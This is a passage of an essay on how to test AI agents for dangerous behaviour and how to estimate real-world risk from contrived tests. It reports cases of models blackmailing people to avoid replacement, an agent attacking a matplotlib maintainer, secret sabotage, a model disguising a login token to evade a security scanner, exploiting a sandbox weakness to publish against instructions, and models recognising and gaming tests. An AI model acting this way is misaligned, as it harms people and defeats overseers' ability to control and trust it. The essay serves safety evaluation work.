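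Agents are harder to replay because each action changes what they see next. OpenAI used 120,000 of its employees' sessions with coding agents and had another language model imitate the tools. When that model had access to the original files and past tool responses, a program used to pick out the simulated sessions did little better than chance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a later simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence about coding at OpenAI, but an agent that manages a company's email meets different situations.

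Outside researchers rarely have private logs. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines public conversations as a substitute. In OpenAI's comparison, forecasts from a public collection were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from the company's own recent data. The public forecasts would be accurate enough to spot a tenfold increase.

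### What a single failure proves

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic calls the blackmail study an existence proof and does not defend it as an estimate of how often models blackmail people. Anthropic had trained its models not to behave like this, even in unrealistic stories, and the study found a situation in which they did so without being told to. One counterexample is enough to refute a claim that a model never blackmails anyone. Hubinger describes the research as a search for the most realistic setting in which models still misbehave, working from both fictional scenarios that provoke misbehaviour and realistic ones that do not.

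The critic who rewrote the story as an ordinary office objected that Anthropic had not said what real situation would produce such emails, or why the model's response would do harm there. This is a different complaint from lack of realism, and it affects the risk calculation because nobody can estimate how often a situation occurs until someone has defined what counts as an instance. The rewritten version, a routine switch from one supplier's model to another's, does describe something a company could look for in its logs.

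For each failure they find, Lynch and colleagues ask whether a similar setup could plausibly arise in real use and whether the model would behave the same way there. They warn that 20 runs per model are enough to show that a behaviour recurs but not to rank the models. A model with no failures in 20 runs could still have a true failure rate of up to about 14%.

Anthropic knew of no real case of this kind in 2025, but Lynch and colleagues now cite one that comes close. A volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used plotting library, rejected an autonomous agent's contribution, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. One incident is not enough to estimate how often this happens, but it is evidence that agents also pressure people outside laboratory scenarios.

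### Questions with preset answers

In many safety tests, researchers only ask a model what it would do, which makes these tests further from real use than the blackmail scenario. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, give the example of a model about to be retired. In the questionnaire version, the model reads a few sentences of facts followed by the question, "Will you create a copy of yourself or not?" An agent at work would instead see lunch plans, office gossip and a fire safety policy, with the news of its replacement somewhere in a cheerful email about the new version. It would have to notice the problem, think of copying itself and work out how to do it.

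They argue that a model's answer predicts an agent's conduct only if behaviour stays the same despite differences in what the model reads, what it can do, how its surroundings respond and how it processes this information. They concede that the evidence against such consistency is preliminary and that the question is still open. Their objection applies less to the blackmail test, because the model in that test read emails and could send them, although the emails contained little except the plot.

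Preset answers also distort the results. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young quote a question from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark built from text adventure games, in which a woman with a gun demands help. The model can help her to advance its own ambitions, pretend to help while working against her, or get itself thrown into the mines to see what is there. A model that would refuse on principle still has to pick one of these answers, so its choice shows only which of the three it ranks highest.

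Wording also matters. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) found that, in moral choices between two actions, some models could not reliably pick the obviously better one because their answers depended on how the question was asked. In the experiment with Claude judges, which are newer models, wrong labels became rarer when the judges could decline to answer and, for one judge, when the grading rules were clearer. Someone who asks a model whether a car should hit the pedestrian or the cyclist should therefore vary the wording, swap the order of the answers, and include braking, refusing and "it makes no difference" among them, because a preference that disappears under these changes was probably created by the question.

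### Models that recognise a test

Even a realistic test with no preset answers can mislead if the model behaves differently because it is a test. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen et al., 2025) compares this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software detected official tests and reduced the engine's emissions while they ran. In the paper's example, a company thinks there is a 50% chance that its coding model is misaligned, and a misaligned model would insert a security flaw in 1% of tasks. If the model passes 1,000 tests, the chance that it is misaligned falls below one in 20,000. But a misaligned model that recognised every test would also pass them all, so the chance would still be 50%.

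The more runs a model recognises as tests, the less evidence the test provides about real use. Suppose a model recognises 270 of 300 runs as tests and behaves well in those for that reason. Only the other 30 runs are evidence about real use. If those 30 also show no harm, they support an upper bound of about 10% on the rate of harm, instead of the 1% that 300 unrecognised runs would support.

Models have become good at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real conversations. They scored each model by how often it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 50%, and the models scored between 76% and 89%. In each company's series of closed models, the newest did best. However, the researchers asked the models to make this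 judgment, and a model working on a task may never consider whether it is being tested.

Some models mention unprompted that they may be being tested. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, found signs of such awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. Other models may recognise a test without mentioning it, and Anthropic says that its Mythos 5 model does not always state such thoughts. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model mentions being tested during safety tests with how often it does so in real use. The rates were similar on most of the developer's tests, but the report cautions that a model's not mentioning a test is no evidence that it is unaware of being tested.

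A model that recognizes a test does not necessarily behave better, and it may misbehave because it treats a simulation as having no consequences. In 12 of its 20 runs in the laboratory sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test. According to Lynch and colleagues, it secretly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. That difference is too small to show an effect in either direction. Claude Opus 4, by contrast, blackmailed far more often when it described the situation as real.

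Better simulation solves part of the problem. For the UK AI Security Institute, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the tools and messages of a real coding assistant in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. When they gave models pairs of ordinary coding sessions, one real and one simulated, the best model picked out the simulated one only 62% of the time. In OpenAI's replay, GPT-5.2 classed 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests. But models still recognised Souly and colleagues' sabotage scenarios as tests, even with the same simulation, because the tasks themselves were unusual.

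Souly and colleagues think this may be unavoidable, and the arithmetic supports them. Suppose researchers run the blackmail scenario 1,000 times a year. If it also occurs 10 times a year in real use, a model given these numbers should assign a 99% probability to being in a test. If it occurs 10,000 times in real use, that probability falls to 9%. The rarest situations are therefore the hardest to test convincingly, even with a perfect simulation.

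A model that behaves well in a test only because it suspects it is being tested might also behave well in the real case, since it would have the same suspicion there. Souly and colleagues make a similar point about tasks that are equally common in tests and in use. This gives little reassurance if the model can tell the real case from the test, for example because a website really responds. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) recommends measuring how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test, and limiting safety claims accordingly. It cites training by OpenAI that reduced covert misbehaviour but also made models more aware of their situation, so some of the improvement may come from models recognising tests.

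### From a failure to a repair

An engineer who works with SOTIF could use a contrived failure before settling the exposure. The failure adds a scenario to the known hazardous area, and the engineer then looks for the triggering condition. In the blackmail experiment, the insufficiency was presumably a disposition to put the goal or the model's own survival above other people's interests. The triggering conditions were the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, because no model blackmailed anyone when the researchers removed both. Developers can then restrict what the agent reads, require approval for what it sends, add a reporting channel or retrain the model. Exposure helps them decide which of these repairs is worth making.

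The retest needs new variants of the test because developers can easily train a model to pass the original. When Anthropic trained a model on near-copies of its tests, the model improved on those tests but not on a broader automated audit that used situations unlike those in training. Anthropic calls such training risky because it removes little of the misalignment and makes the rest harder to detect.

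Suppose an agent meets 10,000 dangerous situations in a year and causes harm in 96% of them. The tested scenario accounts for a tenth of these situations, and training lowers the rate of harm there to 1% without affecting the others. Harm in the tested scenario falls by about 99%, but total cases of harm fall only from 9,600 to 8,650, or about 10%. The developer can no longer use the test to detect this difference, because the agent would now pass it, just as a car that learned to slow down only for white vans would pass a retest with a white van.

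Failures in real use are better starting points for tests, because the situations that produced them are known to occur. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company used internally for tasks lasting hours or days. When a security scanner blocked the model from using a login token, the model split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them where the scanner would not detect it. Existing tests had missed this sort of persistence. OpenAI suspended access, wrote tests based on the incidents, retrained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows a whole task and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the original situations, the monitor caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than the earlier safeguards had, and the company judged everything the monitor missed to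 be minor.

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built another test to check whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when its task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The system card adds that observing no failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings. That caution is especially appropriate here because the test is based on an incident that OpenAI was determined not to repeat.

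### A shutdown that comes too late

Contrived tests check the model for dangerous behaviour, but the people and programs around it can fail too. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied STPA, Leveson's method of looking for unsafe commands, to an agent that runs experiments inside an AI company. The loss to prevent was the theft of the company's research, and the hazard was the agent sending confidential code outside the company. Mylius mapped who controls what, including the monitors, a human auditor and the "blue team" responsible for the safeguards, and asked how each command could be unsafe.

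In one of the unsafe control actions, the blue team delays shutting down the agent after it has tried to send out data. No test of the model alone would reveal this. The next step in STPA is to ask why the team might delay. Perhaps the alert arrives at night, or the staff on duty are not allowed to stop an expensive experiment. A remedy for both would be to suspend the agent automatically after a serious alert and let people decide whether to restart it. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts is a slower version of the same idea.

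The same analysis also counts it as unsafe to shut down when nothing has leaked or to stay shut down too long. An automatic stop makes both more likely, so the company has to choose how sensitive to make it. STPA does not provide the probabilities for that choice, but it can be used to find the problem without data on exposure. As evidence that the method does not take too much work, Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found significant defects. Looking for those defects beforehand would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The pilot concerned the reliability of online services, so it is only indirect evidence about AI agents.

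### Where the comparison with cars breaks down

Waymo can keep its cars to streets it has mapped, but a general-purpose model has no comparable operational design domain. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, observes that models are useful because they can respond to almost anything, which also makes them hard to test exhaustively. A company that deploys an agent can still create a domain for it by limiting its access. An agent that sorts invoices, for example, does not need the chief executive's email or permission to write to outsiders. CSIS recommends such limits, along with monitoring after release because no laboratory can test every use. But many customers want an assistant with broad access, and the limits remove much of its value to them.

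Critics can also point out that a car has a specification to violate, while a language model learns its behaviour from examples. Some developers publish descriptions of how their models should behave. Lynch and colleagues found nothing comparable for Gemini, so they judged its sabotage against Anthropic's principles for Claude, which rule out secretly undermining assigned work. Such principles leave much to interpretation, but so does ISO's definition of unreasonable risk. Even without a complete specification, developers can require that an agent not blackmail anyone.

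Adversaries are a more serious difficulty because exposure then no longer depends on ordinary use. Pedestrians don't step out from behind vans to defeat a car's software, but an attacker who learns that a certain story makes an agent leak documents can email that story to thousands of companies. In OpenAI's tests of hidden instructions in outside material, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 1,000 of them would still have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. Averages over normal use are therefore a poor measure of this risk. Security testers assume that an attacker will find the worst case, and they try to make that case harmless, which is a good reason to keep contrived tests.

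An agent may also bring about situations that testers consider rare. OpenAI told its long-running model to post a result only on the company's internal chat, but the public benchmark's instructions said to publish results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when their isolated environment blocked publication. The new model searched for an hour, found a weakness in the environment and published the result. A forecast based on the earlier models' sessions would have underestimated the exposure, since those models stopped before they reached the weakness.

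Cars also affect their own exposure to danger, though they don't seek it out. The car beside the van faced a dilemma only because of its speed, and testers would have missed that cause if they had started every simulation 15 m from the pedestrian. Testers can similarly run an agent through a whole task and record how often it gets into dangerous situations and what it does in them. This would have a good chance of catching a persistent agent, but it could miss one that waits until nobody is monitoring it, which cars don't do. For that case, Kovařík and colleagues propose that evaluators use game theory to choose tests, assuming that the model will respond to them strategically.
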